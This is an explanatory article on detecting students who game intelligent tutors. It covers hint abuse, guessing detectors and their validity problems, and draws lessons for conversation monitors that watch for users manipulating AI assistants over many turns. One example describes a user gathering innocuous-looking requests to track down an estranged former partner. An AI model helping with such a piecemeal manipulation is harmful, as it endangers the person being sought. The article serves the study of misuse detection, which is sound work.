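# Detecting students who game intelligent tutors: lessons for detecting misuse of AI assistants

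## What is gaming a tutor, and why compare it with misuse of an AI assistant?

An intelligent tutor is teaching software that sets problems step by step, marks each step as the student enters it, gives hints on request and keeps a running estimate of what the student knows. Some students use the hints and marking to get the answers without learning the subject. Researchers call this gaming the system, or simply gaming. Since 2004 they have built detectors, which are programs that check a log of a student's actions for gaming.

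Companies that run AI assistants have a similar problem. A user may try to lead an assistant, over many turns, to give help it would refuse if asked outright, and the conversation is often the only evidence of the user's intent. Research on tutors offers two decades of experience in inferring motives from broadly similar behaviour, including how those inferences go wrong.

### One problem, worked honestly and then gamed

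In a lesson on scatterplots, a student sees a table of cars that lists weight, fuel use, price and colour, and has to draw a graph showing whether heavier cars use more fuel. The student picks a variable for each axis, chooses a scale, labels the values and plots the points. The cars are invented for illustration, but the steps come from a real lesson.

The lesson belongs to a family of programs called Cognitive Tutors, which about 6% of US high schools used by the mid-2000s. As Baker, Corbett and Koedinger explain in *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors*, a wrong answer turns red at once. If the error fits a known misconception, the tutor also shows a short explanation, for instance that a student who put colour on an axis has chosen a variable that would suit a bar chart. A student who is stuck can ask for a hint. The first hint gives the general idea, perhaps that both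 axes of a scatterplot need quantities. Each further hint is more specific, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer.

Meanwhile the tutor estimates the probability that the student has each skill in the lesson, and it holds back new material until every estimate reaches 95%. The method, called Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses the student's record of first attempts. Suppose the estimate for choosing variables is 50%, a student who has the skill answers wrong one time in ten, and a student who lacks it guesses right one time in five. After a correct first answer, the estimate becomes (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. The method then adds an allowance for what the student may have learned from the step. If that allowance is a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%, the estimate rises to 84%, and a second correct answer raises it to 96%, above the threshold.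 A wrong first answer would instead have lowered the estimate from 50% to 20%, including the allowance for learning.

A student who only wants to finish the same problem can get the answers without working them out. In hint abuse, the student clicks through the hints without reading them until the bottom-out hint appears, then copies the answer from it. In systematic guessing, the student types 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or ticks each box in a multiple-choice question in turn, until the tutor accepts something. Either way, the step ends up correct and the finished graph looks like any other student's.

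A patient student can still advance without learning much despite the 95% rule, even though neither trick produces correct first answers. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues pointed out that the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and that teachers sometimes move a slow student to the next lesson so that the rest of the class doesn't get too far ahead.

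The same paper distinguishes gaming, which takes advantage of a system's loopholes, from cheating, which breaks its rules. Companies that coach students for the SAT, the American college entrance test, openly teach them to use the structure of the questions to guess better, and few people object to this as they would to copying a neighbour's answers. A student who games a tutor presses only buttons that the designers put there for students to press, which is a large part of why gaming is hard to detect. Struggling students ought to ask for hints, and some don't ask enough. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes hint abuse as a side effect of very detailed hints, but also describes "help avoidance", in which students who need a hint choose not to ask for one. A detector therefore has to rely on the pace and pattern of the requests.

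### How the behaviour got its name

The behaviour is much older than the term. Baker's retrospective essay *Gaming the System* traces the first report to a 1973 study by Tait, Hartley and Anderson of computer-aided instruction delivered by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. More reports followed in the 1990s, and in 2000 Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger described what they called hint abuse and linked it to poorer learning. The wider set of behaviours still had no respectable name. Some researchers and teachers called it "sleazing", a word coined by a high-school student that was too insulting to use in print.

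Ryan Baker, then working on his thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, held a contest for a better term, and Desney Tan won with "gaming the system". Two papers put the term into print in 2004, the classroom study and a paper presenting a detector trained on data. Together they treated hint abuse and systematic guessing as two forms of the same behavior, which made it easier to look for that behavior elsewhere.

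Gaming is trying to succeed in an educational environment by exploiting properties of the system instead of learning the material and using that knowledge to answer. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) repeat this definition, which became standard, in *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) uses one very close to it. The 2008 paper mentions students who post irrelevant material to online course discussions and students who keep choosing material they have already memorised. It puts the share of students who game at least some of the time at 10 to 40%, depending on the system.

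That definition includes a claim about what the student is trying to do, but a log records only clicks and times. Much of the later argument about detectors comes from having to infer intent from those records.

### The 2004 classroom study

Baker and colleagues set out to study how different kinds of off-task behaviour, not just gaming, affect learning. Gaming was one of six categories on their coding sheet. The others were working, talking about the work, talking about something else, doing something else alone, and doing nothing. Baker later regretted the paper's title because it calls gaming "off-task", even though a student who is gaming is actively using the tutor.

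The study covered five middle-school mathematics classes at two suburban schools in the north-eastern United States. Seventy students aged about 12 to 14 were present throughout. They watched a presentation on scatterplots, took a pre-test, used the tutor for two class periods and took a post-test. The tests were two nearly identical exercises, which half of the students took in one order and half in the other. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before the class began so that dramatic behaviour would not draw their attention. They watched from the corner of the eye while seeming to look at somebody else. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

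The lesson worked overall, with the average score rising from 40% to 71%. Students spent 82% of their time on task, 11% in off-task conversation and only 3% gaming, though the observers saw 17 of the 70 students (24%) gaming at least once.

Gaming took up only 3% of the lesson, but students who gamed more scored lower on the post-test, with a correlation of −0.38. That is about as strong as the correlation between pre-test and post-test scores (0.32), and it weakened only to −0.34 after the researchers controlled for prior knowledge and general academic achievement. Off-task conversation took up almost four times as much of the lesson as gaming, but its correlation with post-test scores was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant. If gaming harmed learning only by using up time, off-task conversation should have had the stronger correlation.

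The eight most frequent gamers scored 8% on the pre-test and 44% on the post-test. Students who were never seen gaming scored 78% on the post-test, but they had started at 49%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at the 24 non-gamers whose pre-test scores were as low as the gamers'. Those students went from 7% to 68%.

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
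| Frequent gamers | 8 | 8% | 44% | 36 |
| Non-gamers with similar pre-test scores | 24 | 7% | 68% | 61 |
| All non-gamers | 53 | 49% | 78% | 29 |

Frequent gamers' scores rose about three fifths as much as those of similar students. The usual summary says they learned about two thirds as much, but that matches the ratio of the final scores, 44 to 68.

The correlation across all 70 students is fairly solid (p < 0.01), but the matched comparison is weaker. It included only eight frequent gamers, and a gap as large as the one found would appear by chance about one time in ten even if gaming made no difference (p = 0.10). The researchers themselves call the result suggestive. Gaming was also seen in only three per cent of 563 observations. That is about 17 sightings spread over 17 students, so the observers can have caught most of these students gaming only once, and a student's place among the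 frequent gamers may have depended on a single observation. Finally, nobody assigned students to game or not to game, so whatever led them to do it, such as discouragement, could have held back their learning in some other way.

Whatever the answer, restricting hints for everybody, or for everybody with a low score, would take help away from students who were using it properly. Every frequent gamer had started with little knowledge, but three times as many students had started just as low and never gamed, and earlier research had found that many such students make good use of hints. The paper therefore proposed that the tutor should detect gaming as it happens and respond only to the students who do it. Baker and colleagues also note in *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* that gaming does the most damage on steps a student does not yet know.

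### The same difficulty in a conversation

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which public records list home addresses, then asks for help wording a friendly note to a letting agent, and then asks what time a certain school lets its pupils out. Each request looks harmless on its own, since a parent new to the town might make it. But if the user has also mentioned a former partner who moved out and cut off contact, the three requests together suggest that the user may be trying to find someone who does not want to be found.

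The user could also be a lawyer, a novelist, or a worried parent in the middle of a custody case. An assistant that refused every such question would fail many people with ordinary reasons for asking, and one that judged each message by itself would miss the pattern. "Manipulative intent" here means a user's aim of leading an assistant, over several turns, to give help that it would refuse if asked outright. Developers have responded with conversation monitors, which read a conversation as it grows and estimate whether the user is seeking harmful help.

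Intelligent tutors and AI assistants both exist to help, and people can exploit the help itself, whether hints from a tutor or answers from an assistant. A single request for help is permitted and usually innocent. Whether it counts as misuse depends on the person's purpose, which the software has to infer from what the person does. Purpose is hard to determine even in tutoring, where observers can sit in the room. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), a study in which students spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, begins by acknowledging that researchers still know little about what students are thinking while they game.

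### How to measure a detector

Comparing detectors in either field requires five measures. For example, a human coder might find gaming in 30 of 1,000 clips. A clip is a short stretch of logged actions that a detector or human coder judges as one unit. A detector might flag 24 of those 30 clips and 97 of the other 970.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the behaviour is present | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
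| False positive | A case flagged although the behaviour is absent | 97 clips |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases in which the behaviour is present | 24 of 121, or 20% |
| Kappa | Agreement between two judges beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Detector and coder agree on 89.7% of clips, where chance would give 85.6%: (89.7 − 85.6) / (100 − 85.6) = 0.28 |
| AUC, also written A′ | Probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance) | The gamed clip gets the higher score in 85 of 100 such pairs: 0.85 |

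The table omits simple accuracy because it misleads when the behaviour is rare. This detector classifies about 90% of the clips correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 97% correctly and have a kappa of 0. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two human coders. The 2004 study could not include this check because its two observers never watched the same student at the same moment. It could show only that they recorded similar proportions of each behaviour.

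AUC has a different weakness: it does not reflect the base rate. Suppose we run the same detector on 1,000 clips, 300 of which contain gaming. If it catches the same share of those and wrongly flags the same share of the rest, it makes 240 correct flags and 70 false ones. Its AUC is still 0.85, but its precision has risen from 20% to 77%. A teacher who knows only the AUC cannot work out how many of the flagged students were gaming.

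## How does a gaming detector work?

The scores in the last example treated a human coder's labels as the truth. People need such labels both to build and to test real detectors, because a tutor's log doesn't show which actions are gaming. Each line records the time, the step the student was on, what the student typed or clicked, the skill the step calls for and how the tutor marked the action. People have to judge which actions are gaming, by watching students or reading their logs, and a detector trained on their labels learns their mistakes too.

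### Labels from the classroom, labels from the log

The earliest learned detectors used live observation, with the same 20-second glances as the 2004 classroom study. An observer in the room can notice things that logs don't record, such as a student doing a sum on paper or asking a friend for the answer. But the observer can hardly tell whether a student waited two seconds or six before a wrong answer, or whether that answer differed by one digit from the previous one. Observation is also slow, because someone has to travel to a school and sit through whole lessons, and may get only eight glances per student.

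Researchers therefore turned to text replays, which are clips of a student's actions printed as readable text so that a coder can label them without having been in the classroom. *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, by Paquette, Baker and colleagues, used text replays from Cognitive Tutor Algebra, which belongs to the same family as the scatterplot lesson. For each action, the coder sees the seconds since the clip began, the step, the student's entry, the skill and the tutor's response. The response is right, wrong, a hint, or a "bug", which is a wrong answer that the tutor recognises as a known misconception. The coder reads the clip and decides whether it contains gaming.

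Because the logs already exist, a coder can work at any time, even on lessons from years ago. Baker reported that the method was about 40 times as fast as field observation and also appeared to produce better detectors.

However, the coder can no longer see the paper or the friend. A text replay also shows only one student at a time. If half the class makes the same run of quick mistakes on a badly worded step, the coder can't know this, and each of those students appears to be guessing.

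### Where a clip starts and stops

One quick wrong answer is weak evidence of gaming, so a coder looks at a clip of several actions in a row. In the algebra study, each clip had at least five actions and lasted at least 20 seconds. If a student finished five actions in less time, the researchers added five more at a time until the clip was long enough. They drew 10,397 clips at random from a school year of logs for 59 students, giving each of 12 lessons equal weight. One expert coder labelled 708 of the clips (6.8%) as gaming.

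That percentage depends on how the researchers cut the clips. ASSISTments is a web-based mathematics tutor for middle schools. It first asks only for the final answer to a problem, and may take students who get it wrong through the steps. Five-action clips would suit this format badly, so Paquette and colleagues made each clip run from the start of one main problem to the start of the next. A clip could contain a single action or more than 50, and 73% contained fewer than three. The researchers dropped the few clips with more than 25 actions, which were too long to show as a text replay, and drew two samples from the rest.

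| Sample of ASSISTments clips | Clips coded | Labelled as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 actions, in the proportions found in the logs | 520 | 18 (3.5%) |
| 4 to 25 actions only | 543 | 46 (8.5%) |

The same expert coded both samples, in mixed order, from the same students' logs. Leaving out the very short clips more than doubled the apparent rate of gaming, so comparing rates across studies is risky. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, a third of the clips contained gaming (39 of 117), but those clips were eight actions long and came from ten university students working on chemistry problems.

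### How far two coders agree

Before a coder's labels are used, a second coder has to label some of the same clips independently to check that the two agree. The usual minimum is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.6. The algebra coder had met it in training with another expert, and the two coders in the chemistry study reached 0.86 on 100 clips.

When a behaviour is rare, two coders can reach a kappa of 0.6 and still disagree on most of the clips that either of them flagged. Paquette and colleagues also had about 600 clips from the scatterplot lesson that two other experts had each coded. One expert found gaming in 29 clips and the other in 33, but they agreed on only 19 of the 43 clips that at least one of them had labelled as gaming. Yet they gave the same label to about 96% of all the clips, and their kappa works out at a little over 0.6.

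Most detectors learn from one expert's labels and are tested against the same expert's labels, so most of the scores that follow measure agreement with a single person. A detector with a kappa of 0.4 falls well short of perfect agreement, but a second trained human might reach only 0.6.

### The first learned detector

Ryan Baker's group built the first learned detector in 2004 for the scatterplot lesson, using classroom observations. The group wanted the detector to judge single actions, but the observers' notes gave only the share of time each student spent gaming, for example one glance out of eight. The notes did not link that glance to particular lines in the log, so the group had no labels for single actions.

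Their solution was a latent response model, a type of statistical model borrowed from psychological testing. "Latent" means hidden, and the hidden part here is the judgement on each action. The model makes a yes-or-no judgement about every action, works out from those judgements how much each student gamed, and compares the result with what the observers saw. In outline, the arithmetic is:

score of an action = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

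predicted share for a student = (actions whose score passes a cut-off) ÷ (all of the student's actions)

The x's describe the action and the w's are weights. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that bring the predicted shares closest to the observed ones across all students.

In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe an improved version from the following year. It starts from 26 base features, two more than the original. Some describe a student's action, such as how long it took and whether the student was using a menu or a text box. Others describe what came before it, such as how many errors the student had made on that skill in earlier problems. The two new features mark skills that most students either knew before the lesson or failed to learn from it.

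The model can use each feature unchanged, squared, or multiplied by another feature. The products matter because speed alone is a poor sign of gaming. Suppose, with invented weights, that an action scores 0.1, plus 0.2 if it was fast, plus 0.1 times the student's past error rate on the skill, plus 0.8 times that error rate if the action was fast. The model labels the action as gaming if the score is above 0.5.

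| Action | Past error rate | Score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.39 | Not gaming |
| Slow | 60% | 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16 | Not gaming |
| Fast | 60% | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.48 = 0.84 | Gaming |

An action passes the cut-off only if the student answers quickly and has been struggling with the skill. A fast answer is probably fluency if the student usually gets the skill right, and a struggling student who answers slowly is probably making an effort. If 12 of this student's 200 actions pass, the predicted share of gaming is 6%. If the observers saw gaming in one glance out of eight, or 12.5%, the prediction is too low, and the fitting process will adjust the weights to raise it, provided this doesn't make the predictions for other students worse.

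The 26 features give 26 plain terms, 26 squares and 325 products, or 377 candidates. The first study had only 70 students, so a careless search would almost certainly find some combination that matched their shares by luck. To guard against this, the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model to all the cases but one, predicts the case left out, and repeats this for every case. In the scatterplot lesson, the features most closely tied to gaming were close to what a teacher would have listed. They included several quick actions in a row, many errors on skills that involved pop-up menus, and quick actions on steps that called for a number.

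Baker and colleagues also trained the improved version to find only harmful gaming, meaning gaming that goes with poor learning, whereas they had trained the original on all gaming. This made the detector much better at telling harmful gamers from students who gamed without learning less, with an AUC of 0.96. Its AUC for telling harmful gamers from students whom nobody had seen gaming was 0.85.

The model separated two kinds of gamer more easily than it separated gamers from everybody else, possibly because the observers only glanced at each student a few times. The group "never seen gaming" therefore probably included some students who gamed when nobody was looking. If the model correctly ranked those students high, the ranking would be scored as an error.

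Both figures describe students rather than individual actions. Nobody checked the model's judgements of individual actions against labels, and quite different sets of flagged actions can add up to the same share of time. The fit therefore gives good reason to believe the model when it picks out a student over a whole lesson, but weaker support for interrupting that student over one click.

### The ASSISTments detector

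Walonoski's (2006) thesis, *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, adapted the same idea to ASSISTments. Gaming has only two obvious forms there, guessing and hint abuse, and he could have written simple rules for both. He used machine learning instead because students who click in the same way may do so for different reasons, and only some of them learn less as a result. He hoped a learned model could distinguish these students from the others.

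His detector used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions about the log. He tried stretches of log from 30 seconds to six minutes long. A longer stretch shows more of a pattern but mixes the gaming with whatever else the student was doing.

Observers saw few examples of gaming, recording it in only 19 of 850 observations and 8 of 145 students over eight class periods. Paquette and colleagues report a kappa of 0.181 for the 2006 ASSISTments detector on new data, which is not far above chance. A second ASSISTments detector, published in 2013, reached 0.370.

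### Rules for using help well

Vincent Aleven, Bruce McLaren, Ido Roll and Kenneth Koedinger used no labelled examples of gaming and instead wrote rules for how a sensible student would use help. Such a student tries a familiar step, asks for a hint on an unfamiliar one, takes time to read the hint, and asks for help again instead of guessing after an error they don't understand. Their help-seeking model compares each action with what the rules recommend, and the departures it detects include hint abuse and systematic guessing.

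The model also flags students who avoid help, whom a gaming detector ignores because they aren't exploiting anything. It uses the tutor's running estimate of the student's skills to judge which steps are familiar. If that estimate is too high, a hint request made in good faith looks unnecessary. The rules also describe an ideal, and many students fall short of it without trying to exploit the tutor, so a count of departures from good help use includes behavior that isn't gaming.

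### Thirteen patterns from one expert

Paquette and colleagues also wrote rules, but took them from the coder who had labelled the 10,397 algebra clips and was already good at spotting gaming. One researcher coded text replays alongside her, listened while she reasoned aloud, and interviewed her about how she reached her decisions.

She interpreted each action, for instance treating a short pause before an answer as a sign of a guess, and at the same time looked for suspicious sequences among the interpreted actions. The researchers split this into two stages. For the first stage, they listed 19 elements of behaviour, including "guess", "similar answer", "same answer in a different place" and "searching for the bottom-out hint". For the second, they wrote 13 patterns, each a sequence of two to four actions with certain elements present. A clip counts as gaming if it matches any of these patterns.

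One pattern has only two actions. The student gives a wrong answer, then quickly enters the same answer in a different step, where it is also wrong. Suppose an algebra problem concerns a taxi that charges $4 plus $3 per mile, and a student leaves this invented log:

| Time | Step | Entry | Tutor's marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Charge per mile | 3 | Right |
| 14 s | Cost of a 6-mile ride | 18 | Wrong |
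| 16 s | Cost of a 10-mile ride | 18 | Wrong |
| 20 s | Cost of a 10-mile ride | 19 | Wrong |
| 25 s | Cost of a 10-mile ride | Asks for help | Hint |

The detector searches the log for the pattern. The first entry is right, so the pattern cannot start there. The second is wrong, which satisfies the first half. The third comes two seconds later, which makes it a guess. This third entry also repeats the 18 in a different step and is wrong, which completes the pattern. The detector then flags the clip, whatever the last two lines contain.

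Small changes to the log would change the result. If the student had waited 40 seconds before entering the second 18, that answer would not count as a guess and this pattern would not match. The pattern also would not match if the second 18 had been right, so it does not flag a student who typed a good answer into the wrong box. But it can flag a student who isn't gaming. The first 18 is an honest mistake, six miles at $3 without the fixed charge, and a student who then decided that the number belonged one row lower would leave exactly this log.

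The researchers had set aside a quarter of the clips before they began studying the expert, and they tested the 13 patterns on those. The patterns agreed with her labels at a kappa of 0.330. An earlier model that had learned from the same data without her help reached 0.24. This is an improvement, but the agreement is still modest given that the patterns came from the person who supplied the labels. Either the patterns leave out part of what she does, or she doesn't always label clips the same way.

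*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) reports the recall and precision behind that kappa. The patterns flag 53% of the clips that the expert called gaming (recall). Their precision is 31%, so about seven in ten flagged clips are ones she judged not to be gaming.

Each pattern covers at most four actions, so the detector cannot take account of what the student did ten minutes earlier. It also gives only a yes or a no, so a clip that barely meets one pattern gets the same result as a clip full of guesses. If the detector flags ten students and a teacher has time for only three, its output doesn't help the teacher choose among them.

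### Letting a program recombine the expert's elements

Paquette and colleagues then kept the expert's 19 elements but had a program look for new ways to combine them. The program generated many possible patterns and selected those that best identified gaming, including some that no human expert had noticed. The researchers also tried simple counts, such as the number of guesses in a clip. To classify clips, they used naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and combines them all into a probability.

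| Hybrid detector | Features | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly patterns | 20 patterns, 2 counts | 0.477 | 0.770 |
| Counts only | 6 counts | 0.332 | 0.875 |
| Both combined | Predictions of the two above | 0.457 | 0.901 |

Patterns and counts improve different measures of the detector's performance. A pattern captures the order of events, which helps the detector decide whether a clip shows gaming and so raises kappa. But a pattern is either present or absent, so many clips get the same score and the detector ranks them poorly. Counts lose the order but vary by degree, so they improve the ranking and raise AUC. The combined detector keeps most of both advantages.

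The jump from 0.330 to 0.457 exaggerates the gain because the higher figure comes from cross-validation, while the expert patterns were tested on clips that the researchers had held back from the start. On those held-back clips, Pinto and Paquette report a kappa of 0.376 for the combined detector. That is still the best score of any detector on this data, but its lead over the 13 handwritten patterns is small, and the test set contains fewer than 200 gaming clips.

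### A neural network that can explain itself

Pinto and Paquette trained a neural network on the same algebra clips. Neural networks can learn complicated patterns, but their thousands of numbers usually don't show a teacher why the network flagged a student. Pinto and Paquette therefore restricted theirs to learning patterns in the same form as the expert's, three actions in a row with certain elements present in each. The network labels a clip as gaming if it exactly matches one of the learned patterns, and the matching pattern fully explains the label.

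Training ran in 50 rounds, with room for 2,048 patterns in each. After they had removed duplicates and patterns that more general ones already covered, 210 remained, and the final detector uses the best 132. On the held-back clips it did about as well as the expert's 13:

| Detector | Kappa | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned model | 0.218 | 0.691 | not given | not given |
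| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 | none (yes or no only) | 0.307 | 0.528 |
| Combined hybrid | 0.376 | 0.876 | not given | not given |
| Neural network, 132 patterns | 0.319 | 0.847 | 0.324 | 0.422 |

(The 0.218 is Pinto and Paquette's figure for the earlier learned model, slightly lower than the 0.24 that Paquette and colleagues reported.)

None of the 132 learned patterns matches any of the expert's. The learned patterns are also much more specific, requiring an average of 12 elements to be present, compared with about five for expert patterns of the same length. A more specific pattern matches fewer clips, so the network raises slightly fewer false alarms but misses more gaming. The network also seems to have learned some chance features of its training clips, since its kappa fell from 0.541 on those clips to 0.319 on the test. The expert patterns' kappa fell less, from 0.430 to 0.330.

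So the network's explanations are faithful, meaning they show exactly why it flagged a clip, but they are not the reasons an expert would give. A teacher may also find it hard to tell from a list of 12 conditions what the student did wrong.

The choice of clips may have made gaming harder to detect. For simplicity, the researchers used only clips of exactly five actions, about 85% of the total. A clip had more than five actions only if the student finished the first five in under 20 seconds, and speed is one of the main signs of gaming. About 6% of the five-action clips contain gaming, compared with 6.8% of the full set, so gaming must have been more common in the discarded clips.

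### Simple thresholds in 2026

Some recent work has gone back to much simpler rules. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, wanted to test AI tutors on imitation students, some of whom should behave like gamers. Language models played both the students and the tutors, but fixed thresholds decided which real sessions counted as gaming. The rules look for any of three signs:

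- a wrong answer in less than two seconds
- a request for the bottom-out hint on the first attempt at a step
- at least three hints within five steps, with less than 30 seconds spent on each response.

Rules like these need no training data, and anyone can check them. But they apply to a whole session and don't account for what came before the quick answer or what the student did with the hint.

Meng and Lin had two people label 100 ASSISTments sessions without seeing how the program's rules had classified them. The coders worked from summaries of each session, which included the sequence of actions, and could choose among several kinds of behaviour besides gaming. They agreed on 84 sessions, with a kappa of 0.78 across all 100. The rules had marked 21 of those 84 sessions as gaming, and the coders confirmed 9, a precision of 43%. Precision might well be lower if the sessions on which the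 coders disagreed were included, since those are likely to be harder to classify.

Seven of the 12 wrongly flagged sessions belonged to students who were "wheel-spinning", meaning they practised the same skill repeatedly without mastering it. Four more showed a mixture of behaviours, and in the last the student had drifted off task. Many of the borderline sessions consisted of wrong answers and hint requests on a single skill. Students who want the answers without working for them produce logs like this, as do students who have tried many times and still can't do it.

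## Does a flagged student really mean to avoid learning?

A student who guesses because nothing else has worked is not gaming under the standard definition, but a log shows only the guesses. A detector is valid to the extent that it measures what its makers say it measures, and agreement with a human coder can't establish that. Two coders who read the same text replay see the same run of quick wrong answers. If honest students sometimes produce that run, both coders will mislabel them, and their agreement, measured by kappa, will stay high.

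Researchers have mostly used test scores as an independent check, because students who are avoiding learning should learn less than their classmates. The check is useful, but test scores measure the result of the behaviour and don't show the reason for it. A bored student who already knows the material can click through the hints without learning any less, and a student who tries hard can guess often and still learn little.

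### Gaming that goes with poor learning, and gaming that does not

Ryan Baker's group found that only some of the students whom observers had seen gaming the scatterplot lesson learned poorly. The group used test scores to separate these "gamed-hurt" students, who had started with low scores and gained little, from the "gamed-not-hurt" students.

When Baker and colleagues trained their detector to find only the harmed students, it distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.96 in the original classes, so the groups' logs must have differed. But part of that difference may have been in what the students knew. The harmed students knew little at the start, and the model's features include each student's past errors, so it could have separated the groups largely by how often they made mistakes, without any evidence of what they wanted.

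The amount of gaming in a class is also a poor predictor of the harm to learning. The second year's students gamed 88% more often than the first year's at the same schools, but a smaller proportion of the gamers learned poorly.

### When the same clicks are study

Some of the harmless gamers may have been studying worked examples, which are problems shown with their solutions. Much research suggests that students learn best from a mixture of worked examples and problems they solve themselves, but Cognitive Tutors mostly set problems. A student who wants an example can get something close to one by clicking past the abstract hints to the bottom-out hint, which looks like hint abuse in a log.

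Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, looked for a way to recognise good use of these hints. They did not try to work out why a student had asked. They estimated how long the student spent thinking about the hint, on the assumption that the thinking produces the learning. A log doesn't record thinking time, so they pieced it together from two gaps:

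thinking time = (time to enter the answer after the hint − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on such a step)

The first bracket covers thought before the answer, and the second covers reflection afterwards, which the log records as part of the next step. They estimated typing time as the shortest time the student ever took to enter an answer, about a second. They calculated the "usual time" from steps that followed one the student had finished without a bottom-out hint. They used each student's medians because a single long break, such as leaving the room, could distort an average. The longest gap in the data was over 25 minutes.

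Suppose two students click through the same hints, down to the bottom-out hint. The first takes 9 seconds to enter the answer, including 1 second of typing, and then spends 14 seconds on the next step, which usually takes 10. The estimate for this student is (9 − 1) + (14 − 10) = 12 seconds. The second copies the answer in 2 seconds, including 1 second of typing, and takes the usual time on the next step, so the estimate is (2 − 1) + 0 = 1 second.

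The data came from an experiment with a geometry tutor in which about half the students had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem. Among 18 students who did not have to, thinking time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain. Among 19 who did, time spent on the justification, a direct measure of reflection, had a correlation of 0.41 with learning gain. Total time in the tutor had a much weaker correlation (0.23, not statistically significant), so the measure wasn't just identifying slow workers. It also had almost no correlation with pre-test scores.

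The groups are very small. With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. Still, the finding fits the research on worked examples, and it counts against any rule that treats every request for the bottom-out hint as gaming. Such a rule would flag both students in the example. What the student does in the seconds after the hint is better evidence, although it is evidence of learning, not of intent. Shih and colleagues point out that their measure applies whether the student wanted an example or set out to game.

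Repeated wrong answers can be productive too. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, Roll, Baker and colleagues followed 38 high-school students through two months of work in a geometry tutor. They compared what students did on each step with how they performed on later steps that needed the same skill. On steps where students knew little, repeatedly trying and failing without help was associated with better learning than asking for help.

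This seems to conflict with the earlier rules on using help well, which recommend a hint on an unfamiliar step. Three of the four people who wrote those rules (Aleven, Koedinger and Roll) also co-wrote the new study. The hints may have been too abstract for students who lacked the basics, or the students who kept trying may have been more determined and would have learned more anyway. Nobody assigned students to a strategy, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

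### A validated detector that found no link with learning

The strongest evidence that a detector can agree with experts and still fail to detect what it is meant to detect comes from an algebra tutor for middle and high schools. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues studied whether a redesigned version of the tutor reduced gaming. They chose the 13-pattern detector because it had generalized better than other detectors to data from other tutors. Earlier tests had compared its flags only with human labels, not with students' learning.

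The first experiment, in autumn 2019, covered 129 students and 98,176 actions. On average the detector flagged 18% of a student's actions, whereas in another mathematics tutor it had flagged 3.5%. To measure learning, the researchers took the share of the possible improvement that each student achieved:

learning gain = (post-test − pre-test) ÷ (1 − pre-test)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, a gain of 0.5. Spearman's rho measures how closely the students' rank order by flags matches their rank order by gain, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). If the flags marked avoidance of learning, rho should have been clearly negative, but it was −0.02.

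Half of the students had used the original version of the tutor and half the redesigned one, and the overall figure combined two different patterns. Students with more flags tended to score lower on the post-test in the redesigned version, as the theory predicts, but higher in the original version, even after the researchers controlled for pre-test scores. The upward trend in the original version was not significant on its own (p = 0.11), but the difference between the versions was (p = 0.007).

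The explanation lay in the kinds of task. The tasks dealt with algebraic expressions such as 3x + 10, many of them drawn from stories, and came in four formats:

- text: type the expression into a box
- table: fill in a table that leads up to the expression
- menu: pick the right description of each part of an expression from a drop-down list
- flipped menu: take an equation and a list of descriptions, and write the part that fits each description

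The detector flags students far more often on menu formats than on tables or text. Trying another item on a list takes almost no effort, so many students do it, including some who are paying attention.

In the original version, all the table tasks came first and the menus came in later units. Students had to master one unit before starting the next, so those who knew more at the start reached the menus sooner and did more of them. If the detector flags an ordinary student on 3% of table actions and 15% of menu actions, a slower student who spends 10% of the course on menus has 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2% of actions flagged. A faster student who spends 60% of the course on menus has 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.2% flagged. The faster student appears to game the tutor much more, even though both students behave like their classmates on each format.

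### Comparing students with others on the same tasks

Exam designers have long had a similar problem. A student who gets seven hard questions right knows more than one who gets seven easy ones right, and item response theory allows for this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. Huang and colleagues did the same for gaming, with tasks that attract many flags in place of easy questions. They left the 13 patterns alone and fitted a second model on top of them:

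log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + θ + format + pre-test + practice + (pre-test × format) + (practice × format)

gaming tendency = exp(θ)

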